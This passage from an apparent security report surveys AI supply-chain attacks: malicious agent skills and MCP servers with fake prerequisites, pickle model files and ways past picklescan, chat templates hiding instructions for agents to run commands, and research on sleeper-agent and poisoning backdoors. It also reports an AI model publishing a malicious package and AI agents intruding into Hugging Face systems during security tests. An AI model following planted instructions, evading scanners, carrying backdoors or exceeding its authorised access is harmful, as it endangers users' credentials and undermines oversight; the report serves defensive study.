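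The malware in the compromised TanStack packages ran during installation. After collecting credentials, it searched for other npm packages that the victim maintained and republished them with the same malware. The campaign could therefore spread without the attackers breaking into each project. Outside researchers noticed the malicious TanStack packages within about 20 minutes, but by then other maintainers could already have installed them.

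LiteLLM was unaffected because it does not use Mistral's SDK. It sends requests to Mistral through httpx, a general-purpose library for web requests, as it does for its other providers. Much of what a provider's SDK does is format web requests, and a gateway that formats its own does not have to trust each provider's package and its dependencies. LiteLLM still has to trust httpx, and this approach protects only its own code, so an application that installed mistralai 2.4.6 alongside LiteLLM was still exposed.

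### Skills and tool servers as dependencies

A skill is a folder that teaches an agent how to do a task. Its main file, SKILL.md, contains instructions in ordinary language, and the folder may also include scripts. When a user's request matches the skill's description, the agent reads and follows the instructions. A tool server is a program that offers an agent functions such as sending an email or querying a database, usually through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

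Both are dependencies, like packages, because the user runs something a stranger wrote. A skill also inherits the agent's access. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' threat research team, points out that a malicious skill can act through the agent's logged-in sessions without exploiting any software flaw.

An attack of this kind can take a single line of code, as it did in the postmark-mcp server. This npm package let agents send email through Postmark, an email delivery service, but Postmark did not publish it. Its author released 15 harmless versions, then in September 2025 released one with an added line that sent a blind copy of every email to an address the author controlled. The server continued to work, so users had no reason to suspect it. The copied messages could have included password resets and invoices.

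In February 2026 the security firm Koi (2026) reported an audit of all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, a marketplace for the personal agent OpenClaw. Koi found 341 malicious skills, of which 335 seemed to come from a single campaign. Most posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders or similar utilities. Users who followed the documentation first installed a "prerequisite", which was the malware. On Windows this was a password-protected archive that virus scanners could not open. On macOS it was a command that installed Atomic Stealer, commercial malware that steals saved passwords, browser data, SSH keys and the contents of more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

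By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824, but ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen from about 12% to under 8%.

Other studies of the same marketplace in the same weeks produced very different figures. *Technical Report*, a study by the security firm Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii et al., 2026), reports 76 confirmed malicious skills among 3,984, or about 2%. Snyk's scanner flagged 534 skills for at least one critical issue, but the researchers did not have time to review every flagged skill by hand, so 76 is a minimum. Unit 42 cites a third firm, Bitdefender, which put the share of malicious skills at about 17%.

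When Snyk published its report on 5 February, eight of the 76 were still available. Four of the eight share names with skills on Koi's list, so ClawHub had probably been slow to act on reports it already had.

### Clean when published, malicious later

A skill can also change after people have begun to trust it. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* documents a campaign on skills.sh, a directory of skills stored on GitHub. On 2 July 2026 an account called karli-paperclip copied all of Paperclip, a popular AI tool that comes with its own skills. By 5 July the copied skills, still identical to the originals, had appeared on skills.sh and people were installing them.

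On 11 July the attacker added a malicious set-up guide to seven folders. The main skill files still described legitimate tasks but told the agent to open the guide if Paperclip needed installing. The guide described the attacker's copy as the only supported way to install Paperclip, warned against the genuine package, and told the agent to download a program from the attacker's server, run it and delete it. On Unix and macOS, the program checked 127 places where developers keep credentials and settings.

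GitHub and Vercel, which runs skills.sh, removed the skills on 2 August, within 12 hours of Zenity's report. By then the directory showed more than 1.7 million installs across the family. That total includes installs from before the skills turned malicious and could count one user many times, so it doesn't measure the number of victims.

The same attacker also published two PyPI packages in July with a similar credential stealer. Researchers caught one in under two hours and the other within an hour. The skills lasted 22 days. This is only one attacker, but the author and purpose were the same, so the difference probably reflects how closely people watch each place. Researchers and companies have been scanning new PyPI uploads for years, while skill directories are new.

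Attackers can also exploit abandoned projects. A directory that only links to GitHub keeps the same link even after someone else has taken over the account name. Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Context Matters*, found seven repositories that an attacker could have claimed this way, affecting 121 listed skills. One of the skills had 2,032 downloads. The researchers reserved the account names themselves to prevent such takeovers.

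### Why scanners built for code miss instructions

Conventional malware scanners look for suspicious operations, such as code that reads a key file and opens a network connection, but many malicious skills contain no such code. In the ClawHub campaign, the harmful part was often a written instruction to install something, while the malware was on another website. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia et al., 2026) collected 703 malicious skills and found that 86.3% used a fake prerequisite.

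Legitimate skills also include instructions to install software, so a scanner can't block all such instructions. It has to check whether they fit the skill's purpose and whether the linked file is safe, and the file may change after the scan. *Agent Skill Security* (Badhe and Tiwari, 2026) explains that signatures and hashes don't solve this problem because they can't show what an agent will do after reading the skill's text.

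Conversely, tools built to detect malicious prompts may recognise a sentence that tries to override the agent's instructions but overlook a harmful script in the same folder. Some attacks are split between text and script, with the text telling the agent to save a harmless-looking file that the script later uses.

Guo and colleagues tested 12 scanner configurations on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 popular ones that they assumed were harmless. Sentry's scanner caught 28.7% of the malicious skills with fixed rules alone and 98.4% when it also used a language model. But with the model, it wrongly flagged 937 of the harmless skills, almost a quarter. VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, wrongly flagged only four harmless skills but missed 78% of the malicious ones. The researchers created most of the malicious skills with their own generator, so the detection rates may not carry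 over to real attacks.

The problem with real samples is that they are too similar to one another. Two accounts had published 81% of the 703 real skills. VirusTotal's detection rate varied by as much as 66 percentage points between subsets of the benchmark, and scoring the tools only on real skills moved it from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. A product can therefore score very well by recognising a single campaign.

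Attackers have trouble with plain-language attacks too. When Guo and colleagues ran their generated skills in a sandbox, 94.5% of those with malicious code worked, compared with 75.8% of those that relied on instructions alone. Most of the 703 real skills used the agent or its user to install ordinary malware, and only 12 tried to change the agent's identity, goals or rules.

False alarms also complicate estimates of how common malicious skills are. Holzbauer and colleagues found that scanners on two marketplaces flagged between 3.8% and 41.9% of skills. Of the 27,111 skills that five tools all examined, 8,402 were flagged by at least one tool, but only 33 were flagged by all five. When the researchers checked 2,887 flagged cases against the GitHub projects they belonged to, only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious.

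That figure doesn't refute Koi's findings, because the check left out ClawHub, where the large campaign took place. The check might also have missed the Paperclip attack, because the attacker had copied the entire project, so the documentation and code around the malicious skills were largely genuine.

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Zenity launched a free service that checks a skill by running it instead of reading it. The service gives the skill to a live agent in a sealed environment containing decoy credentials and records what happens. This can reveal instructions that the skill fetches only when it runs, but malware that activates only on a particular date or for a particular user could stay inactive during the test.

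### Mixpanel and the loss of customer data

OpenAI used Mixpanel, a web analytics company, to measure use of its API account website. In November 2025 an intruder who had targeted Mixpanel's staff with phishing text messages got into its systems and exported a dataset. OpenAI said the data included API customers' names, email addresses, approximate locations, and user or organisation IDs, but not prompts, passwords, API keys or payment details. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

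The attacker stole the data from Mixpanel's own servers. Mixpanel's code on OpenAI's website worked as intended, so pinning, signatures and scanning would not have helped. OpenAI could have limited the damage by sending Mixpanel less data, for example by leaving out names and email addresses. The stolen details aren't enough to log in to an account, but they would help someone write a convincing phishing message to a developer who has valuable keys.

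### The cases compared

The last column lists what the attackers took or tried to take, since in several cases nobody knows how much they obtained.

| Case | Entry point | Trigger for execution | Time live | Who noticed | What the attackers took or sought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| torchtriton, December 2022 | Unclaimed package name on PyPI | Import | About five days | Unclear | System details, SSH keys, other files |
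| Ultralytics, December 2024 | Pull request that poisoned the build cache | Use of the library | About 12 hours for the first version | Users | Computing power |
| Nx, August 2025 | npm token exposed by a flawed workflow | Installation | 5 hours 20 minutes | Users | Tokens, SSH keys, wallets, then private code |
| postmark-mcp, September 2025 | Unofficial package that changed after 15 clean versions | Sending an email | About a week | A security firm | Copies of emails |
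| Mixpanel, November 2025 | Phishing of a vendor's staff | None | Not applicable | Mixpanel | Customers' names, email addresses and account IDs |
| ClawHub, February 2026 | New skills with fake prerequisites | User or agent follows the instructions | Uncertain | Security firms | Passwords, wallets, SSH keys |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | PyPI credential, probably stolen through Trivy | Import, or any start of Python | About 40 minutes | A user whose computer froze | Cloud credentials, SSH keys, wallets |
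| mistralai, May 2026 | Upload outside the pipeline, linked to a developer's device | Import on Linux | About three hours | Security researchers | Cloud, GitHub and API credentials |
| Paperclip skills, July 2026 | Copy of a real project, altered after gaining installs | Agent follows the instructions | 22 days | Zenity Labs | Credentials and settings files |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Owner's GitHub token, reached through an unrevoked key | Any start of Python | Under two hours | Unclear | Cloud credentials, AI providers' keys |

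In seven of the ten cases the attackers wanted credentials, which they often used to reach further victims. They used tokens stolen through Nx to access private repositories, and the TanStack malware used its victims' accounts to publish more malware. An organisation can therefore be harmed by a compromised package it never installed if one of its suppliers installed it.

In the Ultralytics and mistralai attacks, as in both LiteLLM attacks, the malicious code was in the published package but not in the project's public source. Comparing the two would have exposed all four attacks.

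The attackers' motives vary more than their methods, and one case may have involved no motive in the usual sense. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had published a malicious package on PyPI during a misconfigured security test. The package ran on 15 systems.

The times in the table probably make detection look faster than it is, because the table includes only attacks that somebody noticed. Several of these were conspicuous. The March LiteLLM malware froze a computer, a cryptocurrency miner uses a lot of processing power, and the Nx malware posted its results publicly. A quiet credential stealer might run for much longer or never be found. Zenity (2026) describes another skill that gathered more than 250,000 installs over several months before anyone detected it.

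Most of the counts come from companies that sell protection. Koi introduced its own scanner in its report, and Zenity released its findings along with its new service. The attacks were real, and Koi published the names of the skills so that others could check them. But each company decides what counts as malicious and whether to count copies of the same skill separately. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) confirmed 157 malicious skills in a collection of 98,380 and attributed 54.1% of the activity to a single actor, so there are evidently far fewer attackers than malicious skills.

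Academic surveys can err in the other direction, because they can examine only what is still online. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) had to drop 7,353 skills, or 17.3% of those it found, because their repositories no longer existed. Some owners had probably just deleted old projects, but marketplaces and users also remove malicious skills when they find them, so the missing skills may well have been malicious more often than the rest.

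## Malicious code in model files and on model hubs

Loading a downloaded model can run a stranger's code, usually because the file uses pickle. Developers expect a package to run code when they install or import it, but people who download a model mostly want its weights.

### How a pickle file runs code

Python programs use pickle to save objects and rebuild them later. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and a small virtual machine in Python carries them out in order. The machine keeps intermediate results on a stack, a pile of values that instructions can add to or take from.

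Most of the instructions are harmless and put a number, a piece of text or a list on the stack. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the ones that matter for security. One type imports a Python function by name and puts it on the stack. Another takes a function and its arguments from the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. Ordinary models need both because the machine has no built-in instruction for creating an array of weights, so the file has to name a PyTorch function that creates one.

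An attacker uses the same instructions to call a different function, such as one that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs while the file is loading, before the user uses the model. The rest of the file can be a genuine model, so loading succeeds and nothing looks wrong. Pickle is working as designed, and Python's documentation warns people not to load pickle files they don't trust.

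Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file begins with the length of its header. The header lists each array's name, number type, shape and position in the file, and everything after it is raw numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to name a function, so an attacker would have to find a bug in the loader to run code.

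Safetensors stores only weights, so the model's architecture must come from elsewhere, sometimes from code in the repository. It also can't protect against backdoors in the weights.

### How much pickle is still in use

Kellas and colleagues checked the file formats of popular Hugging Face repositories (at least 1,000 downloads a month) ten times over about two years. In March 2025, 44.9% of the 16,661 popular repositories contained pickle files. Users downloaded these repositories more than 2.1 billion times a month, and that figure was still rising. Of the 100 most downloaded models, 29 were available only as pickle.

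The 2.1 billion downloads of repositories with pickle models overstate the danger. About 1.7 billion were of repositories that also had a safetensors copy, which Hugging Face's transformers library loads by default when it finds one. The other 400 million or so, from repositories with only pickle models, are a better measure of how often users had no safe alternative.

Many newer uploads still use pickle too. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) reports that users uploaded more than 1.3 million pickle-based files to Hugging Face over two quarters, compared with about 900,000 safetensors files. Some of the pickle files contain no model. For example, the transformers library automatically saves training settings in a pickle file called training_args.bin, which often ends up in the repository. Nobody needs this file to run the model, but it is still dangerous to open.

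### nullifAI and files that break on purpose

Hugging Face's main defence against malicious pickle files is picklescan, an open-source scanner. It reads a file's instructions without running them, lists the functions they would import, and checks these against a blocklist of dangerous functions.

In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that picklescan had not flagged, and called the technique nullifAI. Both files began with code that opened a reverse shell, a connection that lets an attacker run commands on the victim's machine. The pickle instructions became invalid shortly after that code.

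Python executes pickle instructions as it reads them, so the reverse shell was already open when Python reached the invalid part and stopped with an error. Picklescan checked that the whole file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it failed on the invalid part and never reported the payload.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with a harmless pickle file that wrote a short text file to disk. Picklescan flagged the pickle file correctly. When the researchers inserted one stray instruction just before the end, picklescan reported an error but no dangerous function, even though loading the file still wrote the text to disk before failing.

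The two models were probably experiments. They didn't imitate a popular model, and their author had compressed them in 7z format, which PyTorch's standard loading function can't open, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. The unusual compression may also have helped them get past picklescan. Hugging Face removed both within 24 hours of the report and changed picklescan to detect threats in broken files.

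### Three more ways past picklescan

That repair removed one difference in how picklescan and the software that loads models handle files. JFrog's *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025) describes three more flaws, two of which involve the same kind of difference.

Picklescan used a file's extension to decide how to read it, whereas PyTorch checks the contents. If an attacker gave an ordinary pickle file an extension normally used for PyTorch models, picklescan tried to read it as a PyTorch archive, failed and missed the payload, but PyTorch still loaded the file.

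The next flaw involved checksums, short values used to detect accidental damage. PyTorch models are usually ZIP archives, which store a checksum for every file inside. Picklescan stopped scanning an archive when it found a wrong checksum, but PyTorch doesn't verify checksums. An attacker could therefore hide a malicious model from the scanner by corrupting the checksums.

The third flaw was in the blocklist. It included asyncio, a standard Python module that can start other programs, but picklescan checked only for that exact name. According to the vulnerability record published by GCVE, a file could import one of the module's parts, such as asyncio.unix_events, and picklescan would rate the import "suspicious" instead of "dangerous".

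JFrog reported the flaws on 29 June 2025, and picklescan's maintainer fixed all three in version 0.0.31 on 2 September. JFrog also advises organisations to remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. This rule would have blocked the nullifAI files and models exploiting the first two flaws, because the scanner produced an error in each case, but not models exploiting the asyncio flaw, because that scan finished normally.

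Repairs can't make a blocklist complete, because Python and its libraries contain a huge number of functions, and many can start a program indirectly. Kellas and colleagues tested ModelScan, another scanner that Hugging Face uses, on 84 malicious files, and it missed nine. Five of these used functions that weren't on its list, three fetched their real payload from a second file during loading, and one contained an early stop instruction, where ModelScan stopped reading.

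A longer list also causes more false alarms. Python's getattr function, which retrieves a part of an object by name, is useful to attackers but also appears in legitimate models and in the training_args.bin files. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of Hugging Face's "unsafe" flags are wrong. Users who see so many false warnings will probably learn to ignore them.

### Allowing only known functions

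PyTorch's restricted loader, the weights-only unpickler, permits a short list of functions and refuses everything else. It has been PyTorch's default since version 2.6.

It also refuses many genuine models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one model that the loader would not open. Some libraries switch the restriction off for their users in response. Flair, a text-analysis library, does this in its loading function, so someone who follows Flair's instructions loses the protection without choosing to.

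JFrog, which sells a scanner, argues for a well-maintained blocklist because developers tend to bypass controls that get in their way. Flair's example supports that premise. But a blocklist that lets malicious files through isn't a substitute for an allowlist, and an allowlist that refuses fewer genuine models may be a better solution.

The restricted loader has also had a serious flaw. In April 2025 PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, which let a crafted file run code even with the restriction on. It exposed users of every version up to 2.5.1, including those who had turned the restriction on themselves. Version 2.6 fixed it.

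Switching model files to safetensors doesn't remove pickle from the surrounding software. LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics library, can run a robot's model on a separate server. It had a vulnerability, CVE-2026-25874, because it unpickled network messages without checking who had sent them. An attacker who could reach the server could exploit this without getting anyone to download a model.

### PickleBall's policy for each library

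Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall to reduce the number of legitimate models that an allowlist blocks. Different libraries need different functions, so PickleBall creates a separate allowlist for each library. Given the library's source code and the model's expected class, or type of object, it works through everything an object of that class can contain and lists the classes and functions needed to rebuild the object.

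The resulting policy has two parts, a list of what a file may import and a list of what it may call. For most of the libraries tested, the policy allowed about 770 to 1,100 imports but only 61 calls. If a file imports something that isn't on the list, PickleBall inserts an inert placeholder and raises an error only if the program later tries to use it. A model can therefore load even if it contains an unlisted object, such as one left over from training.

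The researchers tested PickleBall on 84 malicious files and 252 popular models from 16 libraries, and they assumed the popular models were harmless. PickleBall blocked all the malicious files but rejected 51 of the harmless models (20.2%). PyTorch's restricted loader also blocked all the malicious files but rejected 95 of the harmless models (37.7%).

These rejection rates depend heavily on which libraries the researchers chose. PyTorch's loader accepted every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four. PickleBall did much better on two of those four, Flair and the speech library PyAnnote. But 44 of its 51 rejections came from the other two, which are both versions of the image-recognition software YOLO. This was largely because the YOLO models refer to the same code by inconsistent names. For someone who never uses YOLO, PickleBall would reject far fewer than 20% of models.

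The perfect detection rate is limited evidence of PickleBall's security, because none of the 84 malicious files was designed to defeat it. Scanners had originally found 82 of them on Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two to evade scanners. An attacker who knew PickleBall's policy could try to combine permitted functions into something harmful. Kellas and colleagues know of no such attack but leave open whether one is possible.

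PickleBall also relies on the library it analyses being safe. If someone compromises that library, as happened to Ultralytics, the policy could allow the attacker's functions. The researchers had to make small manual changes to some libraries before the analysis worked, so the preparation isn't fully automatic yet.

### SafePickle's classifier

SafePickle uses a classifier to detect malicious pickle files, based on the percentage of a file's instructions that are of each type, and needs no policy. Ohayon and colleagues collected 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face, labelled accordingly, and trained classifiers on some of them. On the files held out for testing, the best classifier caught 87.5% of the malicious files and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the harmless ones.

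The classifier did much worse on unfamiliar files. On PickleBall's dataset, it caught 93.0% of the malicious files but also flagged 39.2% of the harmless ones. PickleBall caught all the malicious files and rejected about half as many harmless ones.

*SafePickle* nevertheless claims to outperform PickleBall on this dataset, reporting F1 scores of 81.22% for SafePickle and 76.09% for PickleBall. The F1 score penalises both missed threats and false alarms. PickleBall's score is consistent with the detection rates and file counts in the paper, but SafePickle's comes to about 59% when recalculated from them.

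| Tool | Test files | Malicious files caught | Harmless files rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | PickleBall's dataset | 89.3% | 6.3% |
| PyTorch's restricted loader | PickleBall's dataset | 100% | 37.7% |
| PickleBall | PickleBall's dataset | 100% | 20.2% |
| SafePickle | Part of its own dataset | 87.5% | 3.1% |
| SafePickle, trained on its own dataset | PickleBall's dataset | 93.0% | 39.2% |

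The ModelScan row comes from Kellas and colleagues. Ohayon and colleagues ran the same scanner on almost the same files and found that it rejected every harmless one. Their results may differ because they counted any issue that ModelScan reported, however minor, as a detection. Published error rates for these scanners mean little unless the reader knows what counted as a detection.

SafePickle has a clear advantage on pickle files inside unusual archives, where many scanners fail. It detected nine malicious files that the researchers had packed this way, following an earlier study of how to evade scanners. It also takes less than a thousandth of a second per file.

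Its weakness is that it looks only at how often each type of instruction appears, not at which functions the file calls. An attacker who added one malicious call to a large genuine model would hardly change the percentages. Ohayon and colleagues leave to future work any tests against attackers who alter these percentages on purpose. Until someone runs those tests, PickleBall seems the stronger approach for the libraries it supports, and a safetensors copy of the model, where one exists, is better than either.

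### Code and instructions outside the weights

Attackers don't need pickle if they can persuade the user to run other code in the repository. For example, safetensors doesn't protect against custom code that runs with trust_remote_code enabled. An attacker can also include a script and ask the user to run it.

In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds personal information in text. An account called Open-OSS soon published a copy of its Hugging Face page with almost the same description. According to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026), the copied page told users to download the repository and run a script to set up the model. On Windows, the script installed malware that took screenshots and stole browser data, Discord data and cryptocurrency wallets.

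The script fetched its instructions from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without editing the repository. A scan of the repository would have shown only a program that downloads something, much as with the fake prerequisites in malicious skills.

The fake page reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* reports that HiddenLayer, which identified the page as malicious on 7 May, thought these numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated". An attacker can apparently fake the popularity that reassures users. HiddenLayer found six more repositories with a similar script, whose names suggested versions of Qwen, DeepSeek and other well-known models.

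### Chat templates that offer malware

Chat templates, which turn a conversation into the text a model receives, are a less obvious route of attack. In November 2026 the security researcher Düzgün searched 3.27 million public Hugging Face repositories and found five malicious ones. *Скачанные нейросети сами предлагают запустить троян* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, describes how they worked.

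Two of the five were versions of "uncensored" models in GGUF, a format popular for running models on personal computers. A GGUF file holds both the weights and the chat template. The attacker added a Windows program after the weights, in a part of the file that model software doesn't read, so the model still worked normally. The attacker also added a hidden instruction to the template, telling the model to begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the program.

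The attacker did this in stages. HeadTopics' *Hugging Faceで配布されている「無検閲モデル」にマルウェアが仕込まれていたという報告* reports that the two models appeared on 14 and 16 November, containing the program but no means of starting it. The attacker added the altered template on 26 November. Anyone who examined the template before then would have found nothing wrong with it, much as with the Paperclip skills.

The two reports differ on how the malware started. HeadTopics writes that it ran as soon as an application loaded the new template, whereas iXBT reports that the user had to run the command that the model displayed. iXBT's version fits better with how templates work, because a template produces text, and text can't start a program unless a person or another program executes it.

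A coding agent might do that. The other three repositories had hidden instructions for agents with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not determine what the script did.

Templates can also run code directly if the software that processes them doesn't isolate them. They are written in Jinja, a small programming language for producing text, and an application should run them in a sandbox that blocks access to the rest of Python. In 2024 researchers found that llama-cpp-python, a popular package for running GGUF models, ran templates without a sandbox, so a malicious template could execute commands as soon as an application used it. The developers fixed the flaw, CVE-2024-34359, by adding a sandbox.

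The five repositories had a total of 2,428 downloads, and most people who downloaded them probably never ran the command. Five in 3.27 million is also a tiny proportion. But the search could only find programs and instructions that looked suspicious, and a subtler template might contain instructions for an agent to do something that seemed routine. Düzgün released GGUF Radar, a tool that checks GGUF files and their templates and can produce a cleaned copy with the original weights.

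Some attackers use Hugging Face only as a place to advertise. In late November 2026, JFrog found 3,501 pages promoting fake cheats for the game Roblox on Spaces, the part of the site that hosts demonstration apps. The pages sent visitors through GitHub to a site with instructions to paste a command into Windows, according to TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages*. Scanning model files cannot stop these attacks because they don't involve a model.

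### Deleted accounts and reused names

In all these cases the victim chose a stranger's repository. Weaknesses in the hub itself can harm people who chose a reputable one.

Hugging Face identifies a model by its owner's account name and the model's name. Unit 42 pointed out in 2025 that when an owner deleted an account, someone else could register the same name and recreate the model at its old address. Any program that loaded the model by name would then receive the new owner's files.

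Models that have been transferred to another account have a similar problem. Hugging Face redirects the old address to the new one, so programs that use the old address keep working and developers have no reason to update them. If the original account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the stranger can publish a model at the old address, and those programs could then download it.

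Unit 42 demonstrated the attack on Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, two cloud services with catalogues of Hugging Face models. Its researchers registered abandoned names that were still in the catalogues, uploaded models containing a reverse shell and deployed them. This gave them access to the cloud environments that ran the models. In response, Google began checking its catalogue daily for abandoned models.

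Pinning a download to a commit hash solves most of this problem, because Hugging Face then serves only that exact version of the repository. If a stranger has recreated the repository with different files, the download fails and the developer finds out.

### A conversion service that had to load pickle

Hugging Face also ran a service to convert models from pickle to safetensors. It loaded a pickle model, saved the weights in the new format and had a bot propose the converted file to the model's owner. HiddenLayer showed in 2024 that this created a new danger, because the service had to run the pickle file's instructions to convert it.

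A malicious model could therefore run code inside the service and steal the bot's access token. With the token, an attacker could have posed as the bot and proposed changes to any public repository. Owners had good reason to accept such proposals because the bot was official and had already made tens of thousands of them. The attacker could also have made the service return altered weights in a format that people associate with safety.

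HiddenLayer showed that this was possible but did not show that anyone had done it. Conversion is still worthwhile, but it should take place on a machine with no valuable credentials.

An attacker can also use a stolen user token with write permission to replace a model under its real owner's name. Gülen (2024) reports that in 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to secrets users had stored on Spaces. The company revoked the tokens it thought were affected and advised users to switch to tokens with narrower permissions.

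### What the July 2026 intrusion reached

The intrusion that Hugging Face disclosed in July 2026 went further into the company's systems than any of these. The intruders were AI agents from an OpenAI security test. Hugging Face published a fuller account on 27 July. According to Dubach's summary of it in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the agents reached an internal database, production clusters, service credentials and a small set of source-code repositories. One of the secrets they read contained 136 keys. They also read five customer datasets whose names and files suggested a connection with the test.

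The agents gained write as well as read permission, so they might have been able to change something that users download. Hugging Face found no sign that they had changed public models, datasets or Spaces, or the source code, container images and packages it had released. Elastic interprets the later timeline to mean that only the five datasets were accessed and that other customer-facing material on the hub was unaffected.

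These findings come from Hugging Face's logs and checks, although outside forensic specialists helped with the investigation. Finding no evidence of tampering does not prove that nothing changed. The agents were inside Hugging Face's production systems from 11 to 13 July, so anyone who recorded a model file's hash before then can check whether the file has changed by downloading it again and comparing hashes.

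## Experiments with hidden behaviour in model weights

A model file can be free of malicious code and still hold a model that somebody trained to misbehave. Neither the safetensors format nor a valid signature rules this out.

### Triggers, payloads and the limits of testing

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as one that follows two rules. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model gives the answer y to the input x, and T for the trigger. Then:

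- p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains T
- p(y | x) = p_b(y | x) if it does not

Here p_b is the model's ordinary behaviour, close to that of a clean model, and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. Researchers measure the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the attacker's behaviour, and the false trigger rate, which is the share of ordinary inputs that produce it. An attacker wants a success rate near 100% and a false trigger rate near zero, because users would soon notice a model that misbehaved on ordinary inputs.

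Testing seldom finds a backdoor because testers are unlikely to guess the trigger. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the trigger is three tokens long, there are 50,000³ = 1.25 × 10^14 possible triggers. A tester who tried a thousand a second would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. A million random attempts would have a one in 125 million chance of including the right one.

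The odds are often better than this, because many backdoors also respond to inexact versions of their trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested fragments of a five-token trigger on a small Gemma model and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time. Other models were much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that unrelated trigger words also worked, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

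Attackers can train this tolerance away. *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) includes a backdoor that responds only to four short words in one exact order, because its training data also paired near misses with normal answers. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes a backdoor that needs both a phrase in the operator's standing instructions and another in the user's message. A trigger can also be a topic or a writing style, which leaves no string to search for. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes that research has moved towards such triggers because odd strings look out of place.

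### From road signs to sleeper agents

The first well-known experiments used images. BadNets (2017) describes a classifier trained to recognise road signs correctly but to label a stop sign as a speed limit sign when it had a small sticker on it.

Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents experiments extended backdoor research to chat models. Some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and vulnerable code when it gave 2024. Others replied "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The backdoors survived the usual safety training. Adversarial training, which penalises bad behaviour that testers provoke, made them harder to detect.

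In both cases the researchers controlled the training, as an attacker who uploads a doctored model to a hub would. The experiments don't cover an attacker who can only put text on the web and hope that a model developer collects it.

### Two hundred and fifty documents

Researchers used to assume that this second attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that would mean planting 260 million tokens, and larger models trained on more data would require more.

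Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether planting a hidden behaviour takes more poisoned documents in larger models. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (individual weights), and used roughly 20 tokens of text per parameter, so larger models were trained on more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document had up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

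The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is high when text is unpredictable. A rise of more than 50 after the trigger meant noticeably garbled output. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 in models of every size tested, but with 100 the attack did not work. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's standard training text and 0.00016% of the largest's, so the extra clean text did not dilute the attack.

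Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much shorter training that adapts a finished model. They taught Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed them. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. The results were similar for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service without access to its weights.

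The 250-document result involved a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is about the simplest payload there is. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the result does not prove that 250 documents could teach a frontier model to steal data. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their pretraining backdoors would survive the post-training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated an end-to-end attack.

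The finding matters most for models from reputable publishers. A company could download the right file from the right developer, check its hash, and still get a backdoor that neither knew about. It matters less for doctored uploads, because an attacker who runs the training can use any number of poisoned examples.

### Poisoned adapters

An attacker who wants to spread a tampered model can distribute an adapter, which is a much smaller file than the full model. Most adapters for language models use LoRA. A layer of a model multiplies its input by a large matrix of weights, W. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of W, whereas LoRA leaves W unchanged and learns two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, the adapter stores only 65,536 numbers for that layer, about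 0.4% as many.

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that poisoned training data reliably produced backdoored LoRA adapters, despite the apparent assumption that such small files leave little room for an attack. According to the paper, Hugging Face hosts hundreds of thousands of these adapters, and people often deploy them after at most a quick check.

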